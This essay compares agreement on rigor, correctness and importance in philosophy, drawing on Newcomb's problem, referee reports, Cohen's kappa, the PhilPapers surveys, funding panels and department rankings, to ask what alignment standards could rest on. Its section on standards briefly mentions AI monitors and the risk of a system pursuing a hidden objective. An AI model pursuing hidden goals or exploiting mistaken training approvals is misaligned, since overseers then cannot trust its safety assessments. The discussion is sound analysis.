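# Agreement on rigor and agreement on importance in fields with little consensus, and what alignment standards can rest on

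## Three judgments about a piece of research

An expert can judge a piece of research on its rigor, its correctness, and its importance. Rigor is how well the work supports its claims, which depends on whether its steps are valid, whether its methods are sound, and whether the author states the assumptions and answers the objections. Correctness is whether the conclusion is true. Importance is how much the conclusion would matter for a stated purpose if it were true.

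Mathematicians have little need to distinguish rigor from correctness, because a proof that survives checking settles whether the theorem is true. Philosophy, by contrast, is the usual example of a low-consensus field, one whose experts persistently disagree about the answers to its main questions. Its journal editors still have to accept some papers and reject others without waiting to find out who is right.

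### One paper, several verdicts

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice that still divides philosophers, and neither answer gets a majority in surveys. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box. A closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The contents are already fixed, and the player, who knows all this, must choose between taking only the closed box and taking both.

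People who take only the closed box nearly always leave rich, and they ask why two-boxers aren't rich too if they are so smart. David Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The closed box was already empty when they chose, so taking it alone would have left them a thousand dollars poorer. The predictor had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally, so the riches are no evidence that those people chose well.

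A one-boxer who regards the puzzle as a curiosity can follow every step, find that Lewis is open about what he assumes, and call the paper rigorous while thinking its conclusion both false and useless. A two-boxer could think that Lewis reaches the right answer but defends it poorly. Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts the two-boxers' reply but sets out to develop it by separating doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Someone who thinks the reply badly needed that work, and who also expects never to meet such a predictor, would judge Lewis's paper correct but neither rigorous nor important.

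Someone can also judge research important without judging it correct or rigorous. An engineer might build software agents whose choices other programs can predict. If Lewis were right, she would have to design them differently, so his conclusion is important for her purpose. She can believe this and still think that he is wrong and has begged the question.

These readers are invented, but at least one real referee has separated the judgments in public. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz published his report on a paper in which the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a theory that recommends one-boxing. Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, but he calls that "a separate point" from why he did not recommend the paper for publication. He writes that being unconvinced was not a reason to turn it down, since published papers rarely convince him either.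 He wanted a paper to make a significant point, be clear, be placed correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one made a significant point but fell short on the other three. He recommended major revisions, but the editors, who had already been through one round of them, rejected the paper.

Schwarz says the paper makes a significant point, but he also says that Newcomb's problem practically never comes up in a world like ours, so someone designing a successful agent could ignore it. Both judgments of importance can be true, because a result can matter to decision theorists and make no difference to an engineer, whose purpose is different. This is why the definition of importance has to include a stated purpose.

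Schwarz is a two-boxer, though, and he calls some of the theory's recommendations "insane". A referee with that opinion may well look harder for gaps than a sympathetic one would, and we can't tell from a single report how much harder. So although the three judgments are distinct, people may not make them independently.

### The parts of rigor

Rigor in a work of argument has three parts: the validity of the steps, the support for the premises, and the coverage of objections. In experimental work, much of the support for the premises comes from the method, including the sample, controls, and measurements. Steps are valid when the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A small proof in Lewis's paper is a good example.

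He wants to know whether one-boxers must at least concede that a predictor could reward irrationality. So he imagines that the predictor changes sides, and will now leave the million only for people who make whichever choice is irrational *by the one-boxers' own lights*. One-boxers rank a choice by the money they should expect, given that they make it. Let *p* be the probability of the million given that the player takes only the closed box, and *q* the probability given that the player takes both. Count in millions, so that the open box adds 0.001, and assume a player who trusts the predictor completely. There are three cases:

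- Taking one box is the irrational choice if *p* < *q* + 0.001. But then the predictor rewards it, so *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, which contradicts the inequality.
- Taking both is the irrational choice if *p* > *q* + 0.001. But then the predictor rewards that, so *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, another contradiction.
- If the two sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Then *p* and *q* are both 0, and the equality fails.

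The new problem is therefore impossible. On their own view of rationality, one-boxers can never expect the irrational choice to be rewarded richly enough to outweigh everything else. So they can consistently reject the moral that Lewis draws from Newcomb's problem, and he admits that the result is "a standoff."

A one-boxer and a two-boxer can both check those three cases and agree about them. They will disagree about the premise on which the rest of the paper depends, that a rational person chooses by what the choice would cause and not by what it is evidence for. Lewis also addresses an objection raised in discussion, that the player may already be certain of taking both boxes, which would leave *p* undefined and break the proof. He answers that someone who is certain of what he will do has stopped deliberating. A reader could reject that answer and still credit him for addressing the objection.

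Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this pattern is general. He observes that philosophers agree almost as reliably as mathematicians about whether an argument is valid in a given formal system. The two fields differ in their premises. Mathematicians start from axioms and proven theorems, while philosophers start from substantive claims about the world, for which the evidence is often very weak and may be only the philosopher's own intuitions. This is Muehlhauser's observation, and he gives no figures to support it. It is also limited to arguments in a formal system, and few philosophy papers are written in one. Readers first have to reconstruct the argument, and they can disagree about the reconstruction.

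When authors reconstruct the argument themselves, they deal with validity quickly. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers states his main argument as two numbered premises and a conclusion, says in four words that it is valid, and then spends pages on whether the premises are true.

The philosopher Bryan Frances, in *The Unfortunate Consequences of Progress in Philosophy*, gives a finer breakdown in the voice of a blunt referee. He lists six common flaws. Two concern the steps: the premises do not support the conclusion, or the argument is such a mess that nobody can say what its premises are. The other four are

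- a premise that the author treats as safe although there are serious arguments against it;
- a premise with two readings, one plausible but no help to the conclusion, the other helpful but contentious;
- a conclusion with two readings, of which the argument supports only the boring one;
- the lack of any small repair that would put things right.

Frances thinks that the greater formality of recent philosophy has reduced the first two flaws much more than the other four. He calls this formality "rigor", using the word more narrowly than this report does. His evidence, he says, is his own reading of old journal articles. But the claim is plausible, since writing an argument out in numbered steps exposes a missing step and doesn't make a doubtful premise less doubtful. He adds that the old flaws were always in those papers, but almost nobody at the time was in a position to see them. So when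 a referee praises a paper's coverage of objections, the praise applies only to the objections known so far.

One of Frances's remarks links rigor to importance. An author whose premise is challenged can always say that she was only assuming it. Her conclusion then weakens from "C" to "if the premise holds, then C", which makes the argument more rigorous but, as he says, less interesting.

None of this is enough to show whether a conclusion is correct. An argument with one of these flaws can still have a true conclusion, as Frances points out, and there can be good arguments on both sides of a question. Christopher Daly, in *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, grants that philosophers have come to agree that many views are viable, but two viable views can contradict each other.

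### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two judges is raw agreement, the share of cases in which they give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when both judges favor one verdict in nearly every case. For example, two referees who each reject 95% of papers at random will agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take the observed agreement, subtract the agreement expected by chance, and divide by one minus the chance agreement:

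κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two referees judge the same 100 papers. They agree on accepting 10 and rejecting 60. Of the other 30, each referee accepts 15 that the other rejects.

| | Second referee accepts | Second referee rejects |
|---|---|---|
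| First referee accepts | 10 | 15 |
| First referee rejects | 15 | 60 |

Raw agreement is 70%, but chance alone would give 62.5%. Each referee accepts 25 papers in 100, so if they decided independently, both would accept 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the papers and both would reject 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.075 / 0.375 = 0.2. The first referee's verdict predicts the second's only weakly, since a paper that the first accepts has a 40% chance with the second, against 25% for a paper picked at random.

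A widely used scale puts a kappa of 0.2 at the border between "slight" and "fair", but the people who drew it up gave no evidence for its cutoffs. Kappa also depends on how often the judges say yes. If the two referees had jointly accepted 35 papers and jointly rejected 35, again splitting 15 each way on the rest, raw agreement would still be 70%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would double to 0.4. Comparing kappas from a selective journal and a lenient one therefore takes some care.

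Chalmers suggests a relative of kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, for measuring agreement in a whole profession. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of judges and can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. All of these statistics measure whether judges agree, not whether they are right, so two referees who make the same mistakes can score a perfect 1.

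### What a standard is for

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they have succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a leading proposal for doing this, which is to let AI agents take over more and more of the research as they become more capable. Agents have begun to do parts of it, such as generating test environments and monitoring other models' outputs for misbehaviour. An agent in training learns from whatever its trainers reward, so the trainers have to define good work explicitly enough to turn the definition into a reward. They cannot rely on real-world outcomes to judge the work, because nobody can safely put a possibly misaligned system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does.

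A standard, in this sense, is a rule for turning judgments of research into a decision. It might serve at least four decisions, and they do not all need the same judgments.

Of the three judgments, deciding whether a piece of research should be published requires the lowest standard. Schwarz was willing to see a theory he thinks is wrong published, provided its defenders stated it clearly and argued for it properly. That is reasonable, because other people can then respond to it. Frances notes that even a bad argument can be worth publishing if it is original and someone else can repair it. However, Schwarz puts acceptance rates at highly ranked philosophy journals below 5%, so their editors also have to choose among papers that are good enough to publish.

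A funder usually decides before the work exists, so there is no rigor to inspect. The funder can judge only the importance of the question and the applicant's competence, meaning their ability to produce rigorous work. Bowkis and colleagues expect that once AI agents do most of the research, people will be in something like a funder's position, reading the agents' output, steering at a high level and allocating resources. They count steering among the tasks that are hard to check, because it requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

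Rewarding an AI system differs from both because the verdict changes the system that did the research. A philosopher whose paper gets a bad report can decide that the referee was wrong, but trainers adjust an AI system towards whatever the judges approved, including anything they approved by mistake.

A result needs to be correct when someone relies on it. In alignment, the result that matters most is what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. A journal can publish a paper that its reviewers find well argued but doubt, whereas a developer who releases a system based on this estimate needs it to be right. She also has to combine many pieces of research into one number. If those pieces share assumptions or methods, their errors may be correlated, and the total can be badly overconfident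 even when no single piece is wrong, which she might discover only after the release.

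## How far philosophers agree on conclusions

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers about their views in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research. The results are the best evidence available on how far philosophers agree about which views are correct.

### How the surveys worked

*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) describes the first survey. They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, and 931 (47.2%) completed it. Most of the departments were in English-speaking countries and had scored at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, which ranks departments by averaging philosophers' ratings of them. Bourget and Chalmers added ten others of similar strength in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. They acknowledge that the results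 are a much poorer guide to what philosophers in other traditions believe.

The survey had 30 questions, each a short label with two to four answers, such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it. They could also say they were undecided, accepted both answers or neither, found the question too unclear, thought there was no fact of the matter, or didn't know the issue well enough. The labels are crude, but Bourget and Chalmers thought longer descriptions would only bring in new ambiguities.

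Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the second survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who publish in English or teach in an English-speaking country, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The survey now had 100 questions. Everyone got the same 40 main questions and a random ten of the other 60, and could then carry on with the rest, as 925 did.

The published percentages combine people who accept an answer with people who lean toward it, so a philosopher with a slight inclination counts as much as one who is certain. Someone who endorses two answers counts toward both. The main 2020 figures also leave out anyone who skipped the question or felt unfamiliar with it, which makes a big difference for Newcomb's problem because about 40% of respondents didn't answer it. Of those who did, 39.0% would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one. As shares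 of all 1,785 respondents, these figures fall to 23.4% and 18.7%.

A response rate of 23% is low. Bourget and Chalmers compared the respondents with their database and found too many specialists in metaphysics and epistemology and too few women. Reweighting the answers to correct for this changed no result on the main questions by as much as four percentage points. They could not correct for traits the database doesn't record. For example, philosophers who hate reducing their views to short labels have an obvious reason not to reply, and they may also be less likely to hold one of the standard positions.

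### What philosophers answered in 2020

The table gives the results for eight of the main questions. The explanations in parentheses were not part of the survey.

| Question | Accept or lean toward | Other |
|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-skeptical realism (it exists and we can know about it) 79.5%; idealism 6.6%; skepticism 5.4% | 9.8% |
| A priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't rest on experience) | Yes 72.8%; no 18.5% | 8.7% |
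| Science | Realism (successful theories describe even unobservable things roughly as they are) 72.4%; anti-realism 15.0% | 12.8% |
| God | Atheism 66.9%; theism 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Free will | Compatibilism (we could be free even if earlier events determine our choices) 59.2%; libertarianism (we are free, and they don't) 18.8%; no free will 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Mind | Physicalism (the mind is wholly physical) 51.9%; non-physicalism 32.1% | 15.9% |
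| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics (character comes first) 37.0%; deontology (duties) 32.1%; consequentialism (outcomes) 30.6% | 18.2% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0%; one box 31.2% | 30.2% |

No answer reached 80% on any of the 40 main questions, and on 16 of them no answer reached 50%. A few of the additional questions produced more agreement. For example, 81.7% thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances. The most lopsided result came from a question about which groups have conscious members, where 95.1% accepted that some adult humans are conscious and two respondents rejected this.

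Majorities can make a profession look more united than it is. Of the respondents who took a side on physicalism, 62% were for it and 38% against. Two of them picked at random would agree 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. The same calculation gives 51% for Newcomb's problem, 66% for the existence of God, and 76% for the external world.

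Some answers also depended on the order of the questions. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Among respondents who took a side on the trolley problem, 89.2% would divert the trolley when they saw one of the two cases first, and 77.5% when they saw the other first. Such order effects seem to be unusual, though. Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of questions, and only one other effect was still statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They had not predicted that effect, and they leave open whether it is real or a random fluctuation.

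They also asked philosophers about philosophy itself. When asked about its most important aim, 55.8% chose understanding, 42.2% truth or knowledge, and 31.2% wisdom. Many chose more than one, and only 17.7% chose truth or knowledge alone. When asked how much philosophical knowledge there is, 56.2% answered "a lot", 32.5% "a little" and 3.6% "none". For philosophical progress, 41.7% answered "a lot", 46.6% "a little" and 3.8% "none".

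Most philosophers believe their field has a lot of knowledge, even though they are divided. A respondent who is sure she knows the answer to a question can count it as philosophical knowledge even if half her colleagues get it wrong. She may also be thinking of smaller results, which the survey mostly did not cover.

### Specialists

If philosophers disagree mainly because most of them are answering questions outside their own field, specialists should agree more. They do on Newcomb's problem. When "other" answers are excluded, 22.7% of decision theorists would take one box, compared with 46.1% of other philosophers. Two randomly chosen decision theorists would therefore agree about 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for two randomly chosen philosophers from outside the field.

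Specialists are sometimes more divided than non-specialists on questions in their own field. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, debate contextualism, the view that the standard for truly saying "she knows" varies with the speaker's situation. Among non-specialists who gave one of the standard answers, 71.3% favored contextualism, compared with 49.8% of epistemologists.

The largest gap by far was in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists but only 17% of other philosophers were theists. Studying the arguments may lead people to believe in God, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say they cannot tell from their data which way the influence runs. People seem less likely to go into decision theory because they were already two-boxers, although they could easily have picked up the view from their teachers.

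### What changed between 2009 and 2020

To compare the two surveys fairly, Bourget and Chalmers looked only at departments chosen by similar criteria in both years. They measured the "swing" toward each answer. For each year, they took the share of philosophers who chose only that answer and subtracted the average share across all the answers to the question. The swing is how much this difference changed from the first survey to the second.

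Support for most views hardly changed. Taking both boxes went from 31.4% to 31.2%, and physicalism from 56.5% to 57.4%. These figures are not comparable with the table above, because they come from a narrower group and count people who skipped the question as "other". The largest swings were 7.5 points away from invariantism, the main rival to contextualism, and 6.7 points toward non-classical logic, which gives up some standard logical laws.

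Even these swings are weaker evidence of changing opinion than they appear. Support for non-classical logic rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. Most of the swing came from a fall in support for classical logic, from 51.6% to 39.8%, while "other" rose from 33.0% to 43.2%. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers at once, and this comparison counts anyone who did so as "other", so some of the apparent change may be due to the form.

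Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took part in both surveys. Most swings in this group were below two points, which they think supports the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But these are net figures, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The surveys were also only eleven years apart, which is a short time for agreement to form on questions that are often centuries old.

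### What philosophers think their colleagues believe

Right after the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a metasurvey. For each question, respondents estimated what percentage of the target group would accept or lean toward each answer, and what percentage would give some other response. Individual philosophers were usually quite inaccurate. The community as a whole also substantially overestimated the popularity of some important positions and underestimated that of others.

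Bourget and Chalmers think such mistakes affect how people write. Philosophers treat some views as received wisdom, which an author can assume without much argument. Whether a view has this status depends less on what most philosophers believe than on what most of them think the majority believes. Bourget and Chalmers imagine a philosopher who accepts the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which are not. She thinks the distinction would make her article stronger, but leaves it out because she wrongly assumes that nearly everyone rejects it. Of the 2009 respondents, 65% accepted it or leaned toward it.

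Respondents in the two surveys did not rate the quality of anyone's work, so the results cannot show whether philosophers agree about rigor or competence. People who say philosophers do agree about these are giving their impression of what their colleagues think, and the metasurvey is a reason not to accept such impressions without evidence.

Two of the additional questions in 2020 were about the strength of arguments. One was about the strongest argument for theism, and the most popular answer, the cosmological argument, got only 20.9%. It reasons from the existence of the world to a cause of it. Since most respondents are atheists, many of them must have been picking the best of several arguments whose conclusion they reject, which is closer to a judgment of rigor than anything else in the surveys. The other question was about the strongest response to skepticism about the external world,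 and the top two answers got 22.8% and 22.1%. But philosophers could disagree about which of five arguments is strongest and still agree that a particular paper defends one of them well.

### Chalmers and van Inwagen on convergence

In the paper on progress discussed earlier, Chalmers uses the 2009 results to argue that philosophers have made less progress than scientists in one important respect. He does not deny that they have made some. His claim is that philosophers have not achieved "large collective convergence to the truth" on their big questions, and he defines most of the words in it:

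- The big questions of a field at a given time are the ones its members would list as such, for example how the mind relates to the body, or whether there is a god.
- Collective convergence is the increase, over some period, in how many members of the field agree on the answer that is dominant at the end.
- Convergence is large if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on their own big questions over the same period.

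Chalmers's first premise is that philosophers have not converged on answers, true or false, as much as scientists have. His second is that if this is true, philosophers have not converged as much on the truth either. The second premise could be false, though it sounds trivial, because scientists might have converged strongly on errors while philosophers converged weakly on the truth. Chalmers considers this unlikely, because when scientists agree, they are at least as likely to be right as philosophers are when they agree.

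As evidence for the first premise, Chalmers picks out eight of the 2009 survey's questions as clearly among the big questions of the past. An answer got more than 60% on only two of them, God and the external world. But a single survey cannot show whether agreement has grown. Chalmers says we would also need the same survey from 1809 and 1909, and similar surveys of the sciences, none of which exist.

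As a substitute, he compares two lists of problems. The mathematician David Hilbert published 23 open problems in 1900, and mathematicians have since clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it, and they have come close on almost none.

The comparison is a little unfair to philosophers. Hilbert chose problems that he hoped mathematicians would solve in the new century, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had long gone unsolved. A better test would start from the technical problems philosophers were working on in 1900, but Chalmers has no such list. Still, most of Hilbert's problems were hard enough to occupy mathematicians for decades, so the comparison is some evidence that philosophers reach agreement less often than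 mathematicians do.

Like Muehlhauser, Chalmers traces the difference largely to the premises. Proofs and experiments establish strong conclusions from premises that nearly everyone in the field accepts. He calls an argument "decisive" if it uses only premises and steps that the community thinks nobody can deny, except perhaps by giving up a great deal. When he asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly all of them regard as successful, they suggested plenty, but the great majority were against fairly specific views. An argument for a positive answer to a big question nearly always needs a premise that opponents can reject without much embarrassment. They reject it and adjust their position, which leads to what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". For example, an argument might refute one version of utilitarianism but not a more careful one.

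Chalmers takes his inspiration from the metaphysician Peter van Inwagen, who goes further and calls disagreement in philosophy "pervasive and irresoluble". Van Inwagen grants that elementary-particle physicists also disagree at the frontier of their field, but they have a large body of settled theory. "The cutting edge of philosophy, however, is pretty much the whole of it," he writes. He thinks that if philosophers agree on anything, it is on negative theses, such as that knowledge is not simply justified true belief.

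No survey can show that a disagreement is irresoluble, because that is partly a claim about the future. But the 2020 survey casts some doubt on his example. Philosophers have long treated the case against the justified-true-belief analysis as a model of a successful argument, and Chalmers also cites it as a point on which they have converged. Yet 23.6% of respondents accepted or leaned toward "justified true belief" as the analysis of knowledge. Some of them may have meant that it is roughly right or needs a small addition, which they couldn't express by choosing that short label. Even so, this is much more dissent than either philosopher's account implies, and it suggests that philosophers may overestimate their agreement even on their favorite example of it.

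### Have philosophers stopped asking the questions they solved?

One objection to this evidence is that the surveys select for disagreement. Bourget and Chalmers chose widely discussed topics, and each allowed himself one "pet question" from his own research. Philosophers don't keep discussing questions they all answer the same way. A survey of mathematicians that covered only unproven conjectures would also make mathematics look divided.

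Chalmers accepts the point for any single survey. He expects agreement on the big questions of any given moment to be low in every field, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big. He therefore defines his thesis in terms of convergence over time. The surveys support that thesis much less than their percentages suggest, so his argument depends more on Hilbert and Russell.

Daniel Stoljar makes a more general case for optimism in *Philosophical Progress* (2017). He argues that pessimists confuse topics with problems. Philosophers still write about the mind and the body, as Descartes did, but they are trying to solve a different problem. When philosophers solve a problem, a related one often replaces it under the same name, so they seem to have made no progress. Stoljar thinks they have solved many problems and can reasonably expect to solve more.

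Chalmers suggests that philosophers may have settled whether all people are equal and whether certain versions of idealism are viable. These then dropped off the list of big questions. Other questions moved into new disciplines, such as physics long ago and psychology, linguistics and economics later. He replies that such cases are a smaller proportion of the big questions in philosophy than in the hard sciences. He adds that anyone who says philosophy looks stagnant because its most successful parts keep leaving has accepted his thesis and is offering an explanation for it.

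Much of the dispute between Stoljar and Chalmers depends on how one counts problems. Philosophers have solved quite a few if every version of the mind-body problem counts separately. But if there is one question, whether the mind is physical, they have ruled out some bad answers and still split 62 to 38. The two philosophers could agree about everything that has happened since Descartes and still describe it differently. Chalmers describes Stoljar as defending the claim that there is *some* progress. Chalmers accepts that claim but denies that there has been as much progress as in the hard sciences.

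Stoljar's argument also works only if the old problems were solved, not just abandoned. Philosophers can stop discussing a problem because they have answered it, or because they got bored or ran out of new things to say. Someone could tell these cases apart by asking philosophers today about the problems of 1800 and seeing whether they agree on the answers. The PhilPapers surveys covered old problems only incidentally, when those problems were still in dispute.

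Lewis Ross of the LSE writes in *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, 2026) that philosophers now divide their labor as scientists do, breaking big questions into ever smaller ones and publishing thousands of papers on them. This makes sense if they can build on each other's results, but they are notoriously reluctant to take a colleague's findings on trust, and most papers seem to increase disagreement. Ross worries that a great deal of effort, and many careers, go into work that settles nothing.

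Ross suggests looking for progress in the small research communities within philosophy instead of in the profession as a whole. On this view, extreme pessimism about relying on other philosophers' findings is a mistake, and the division of labor has a purpose. He even thinks many of the big questions may, in some sense, already have answers.

This is compatible with Chalmers's thesis, which is about the whole profession. He allows that a group such as the logical empiricists, who tried to rebuild philosophy on logic and observation in the early twentieth century, might have converged on the truth without persuading anyone else. But when communities give incompatible answers to the same question, at most one of them can be right. Agreement within a community is also weak evidence that its answer is right, since people who reject its assumptions are unlikely to join. A member may know the answer,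 as Ross hopes, but an editor or funder who belongs to none of these communities still has to decide which to believe.

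## Whether philosophers agree on who does competent work

A funder who cannot tell which philosophers are right could still back the competent ones, provided philosophers agree on who they are. Many people think philosophers do agree on this. They typically imagine two philosophers who have argued about the mind for thirty years, each convinced that the other is wrong, but who name the same people when a department asks them whom to hire. Such agreement is possible because a philosopher can be competent and still be mistaken.

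It is harder to say whether the picture is accurate. The PhilPapers surveys did not cover this question, so the evidence has to come from sources such as funding panels, department rankings, journals, and what philosophers say about their colleagues.

### Lamont's funding panels

In *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how academics judge each other's proposals. She covered twelve funding panels in five American competitions in the humanities and social sciences. She interviewed 81 panelists and program officers (the funders' staff who run the panels) and observed three of the panels. Panelists told her what they had argued about particular proposals, how their arguments differed from other people's, and what happened in each case. She could also read the evaluations they had written before meeting.

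She compared six disciplines:

- Historians were among the most consensual. They shared a sense of craft, so they could recognize careful work even when they disagreed about theory.
- Economists also agreed readily, but through mathematical formalism.
- Political scientists were divided between formal or statistical work and more interpretive approaches.
- Anthropologists worried about the boundaries of their field and about which proposals fell inside them.
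- Literary scholars often doubted that quality exists independently of whoever is judging it, which made common standards hard to defend.
- Philosophers stressed logic and rigor and thought their field more demanding than the others, but they had trouble convincing the rest of the panel.

*Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes an interview in which Lamont calls philosophy a "problem discipline" and says that program officers define it as one. She says philosophers do not believe that anyone else is qualified to evaluate their work. The other panelists found this frustrating and often dismissed what the philosophers told them as "misplaced intellectual superiority."

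Most of the conflict that Lamont describes is between philosophers and non-philosophers, so it is weak evidence against a shared sense of competence among philosophers. She does say that philosophers' taste for dispute makes it difficult to reach consensus on a philosophy proposal. But a multidisciplinary panel includes only a few philosophers, so it is a poor place to observe whether they agree with one another. The panels also judged the value of proposals, which depends on the importance of the topic as well as the applicant's competence.

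The agreement that Lamont found in other fields also needs careful interpretation, because some of it may come from deference. In *Response*, Lamont (2010) lists deferring to expertise among the unwritten rules that panelists followed. When a mixed panel unanimously funds a historian, the decision can therefore reflect the opinion of a single historian on the panel, which the other members accepted. Lamont and Katri Huutoniemi later compared these panels with Finnish ones and found less deference on panels from a single discipline, where several members knew the subject and could disagree. Lamont takes no position on whether peer review is fair overall, and claims only that the great majority of reviewers think it is.

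### Agreement that outsiders do not share

Suppose philosophers agree about who does competent work, but nobody else can tell. Their agreement would still help a philosophy department hire someone its members will respect. It would be less useful as the basis of a public standard, because most people who have to rely on such a standard are outsiders. A government agency that accepts an argument for the safety of an AI system has to explain its decision to people who could not have assessed the argument themselves.

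When philosophers agree on who does competent work, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement comes from shared skill or shared taste. Astrologers could all agree on who casts a horoscope properly, but that would give the rest of us no reason to consult one. A field's existing members also choose its new ones, so students who write what their professors admire are more likely to become professors.

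Outsiders can't follow most mathematics either, but hardly anyone thinks that mathematicians' standards are a matter of taste. Outsiders have other reasons to trust mathematicians. Engineers use their results to build bridges that stay up, and mathematicians who start out disagreeing about a theorem usually end up agreeing. Philosophers can offer much less evidence of this kind, since they remain divided on most of their main questions. That is why it's a problem that only philosophers can judge philosophy.

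History and economics, the two consensual fields in Lamont's study, are somewhere in between. A patient outsider can look up a historian's sources and see whether they support the claim. An outsider who knows some mathematics can check an economist's derivation, although a correct derivation doesn't show that the model resembles any actual economy.

Lamont may also have looked at the wrong outsiders. Harry suspects that philosophers have more to do with other disciplines than most humanities scholars do, but that many of these disciplines are outside the humanities. A philosopher of physics might find it frustrating to talk with an anthropologist, yet find that physicists share her opinion of who in her field does good work. If physicists did agree with her, that would support a public standard better than any amount of agreement among philosophers.

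### The Philosophical Gourmet Report

The Philosophical Gourmet Report is the closest thing to a mass poll on philosophers' abilities. Bourget and Chalmers used it to choose departments for their first survey. The report's founder, Brian Leiter, had philosophers score the faculties of other departments from 0 to 5. The sociologist Kieran Healy analyzed the scores and concluded that philosophy is a "high consensus field". Leiter Reports' *Is "Relatively High Consensus" in Philosophy a Good Thing?* (2005) discusses this finding.

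Healy later published more detailed analyses of the 2006 scores, which came from 269 raters. In *rating and specialties*, Healy (2012) recalculated the overall ranking using the votes of one specialty at a time, such as ethicists or philosophers of mind. New York University stayed in the top five whichever specialists voted. The Australian National University was usually in the top 20, but one group of specialists might have put it as low as 40th. Agreement was greatest about the top seven or eight departments, weakest from the middle of the table to the lower middle, and somewhat stronger again for the bottom 20 or so.

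In *Ratings and Field Position*, Healy (2012) did the same with raters grouped by the rank of their own departments. The groups produced nearly the same order, although raters at low-ranked departments gave higher scores. Scores also varied by country, with the median British rater giving an average of 3.35 and the median American 2.98.

These results rule out one way in which philosophers could have disagreed. Ethicists do not have one ranking and metaphysicians another, and people at modest departments do not secretly despise the famous ones. But Healy was comparing the averages of groups, and averages can agree closely when individuals do not. Suppose the scores of any two raters have a correlation of *r*, and we split the raters at random into two groups of *n*. The expected correlation between the two groups' averages is

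*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is only 0.2 and each group has 40 members, this comes to 8 / 8.8, or about 0.91. The two groups would produce very similar rankings even though one rater's scores were a poor guide to another's. The same formula explains why the specialties might differ more than the groups based on rank, since Healy had fewer than ten raters in several specialties and averages over so few people are unstable. We therefore can't infer from the similarity of the rankings how much individual philosophers agree about departments, though this doesn't show that they disagree.

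It is also unclear what the raters were judging. The median rater scored 77 departments. The 99 departments in the first PhilPapers survey had about 20 regular faculty members each, so a typical rater was assessing about 1,500 philosophers. No one has carefully read the work of 1,500 colleagues. For most departments the raters must have relied on reputation, which they could look up in earlier editions of the same report.

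Vargas (2009) draws roughly this distinction. He thinks the report probably fails as a measure of faculty quality but is likely the best available guide to reputation, at least among mainstream, research-active philosophers in the English-speaking world. Healy (2006), in *University Wealth and Philosophical Reputation*, found that a department's reputation was fairly strongly related to the size of its university's endowment at private American universities, and less strongly at public ones. This fits the suspicion that some of a department's reputation comes from its university, but it doesn't show that raters were impressed by money, since rich universities can afford to hire better philosophers.

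The way the report recruits its evaluators could also produce agreement. According to the Philosophical Gourmet Report, members of its advisory board nominate the evaluators and take part in the surveys themselves. If they nominate people whose judgment they respect, they will tend to nominate people who judge as they do. Bruya raises five objections to the report's methods in *Appearance and Reality in the Philosophical Gourmet Report* and concludes that the report is "severely flawed".

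Even a perfect survey of this kind would mix competence with importance. Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who was on the advisory board, points out that someone can rate a department highly because its members do high-quality work or because they work on important subjects. Some of the consensus must be about which subjects matter. Hurka thought philosophers agreed about this rather too much, and complained that so many dissertations were on topics he found overdiscussed. Two departments with equally careful philosophers could rank far apart because one specialized in metaphysics and the other in something less fashionable.

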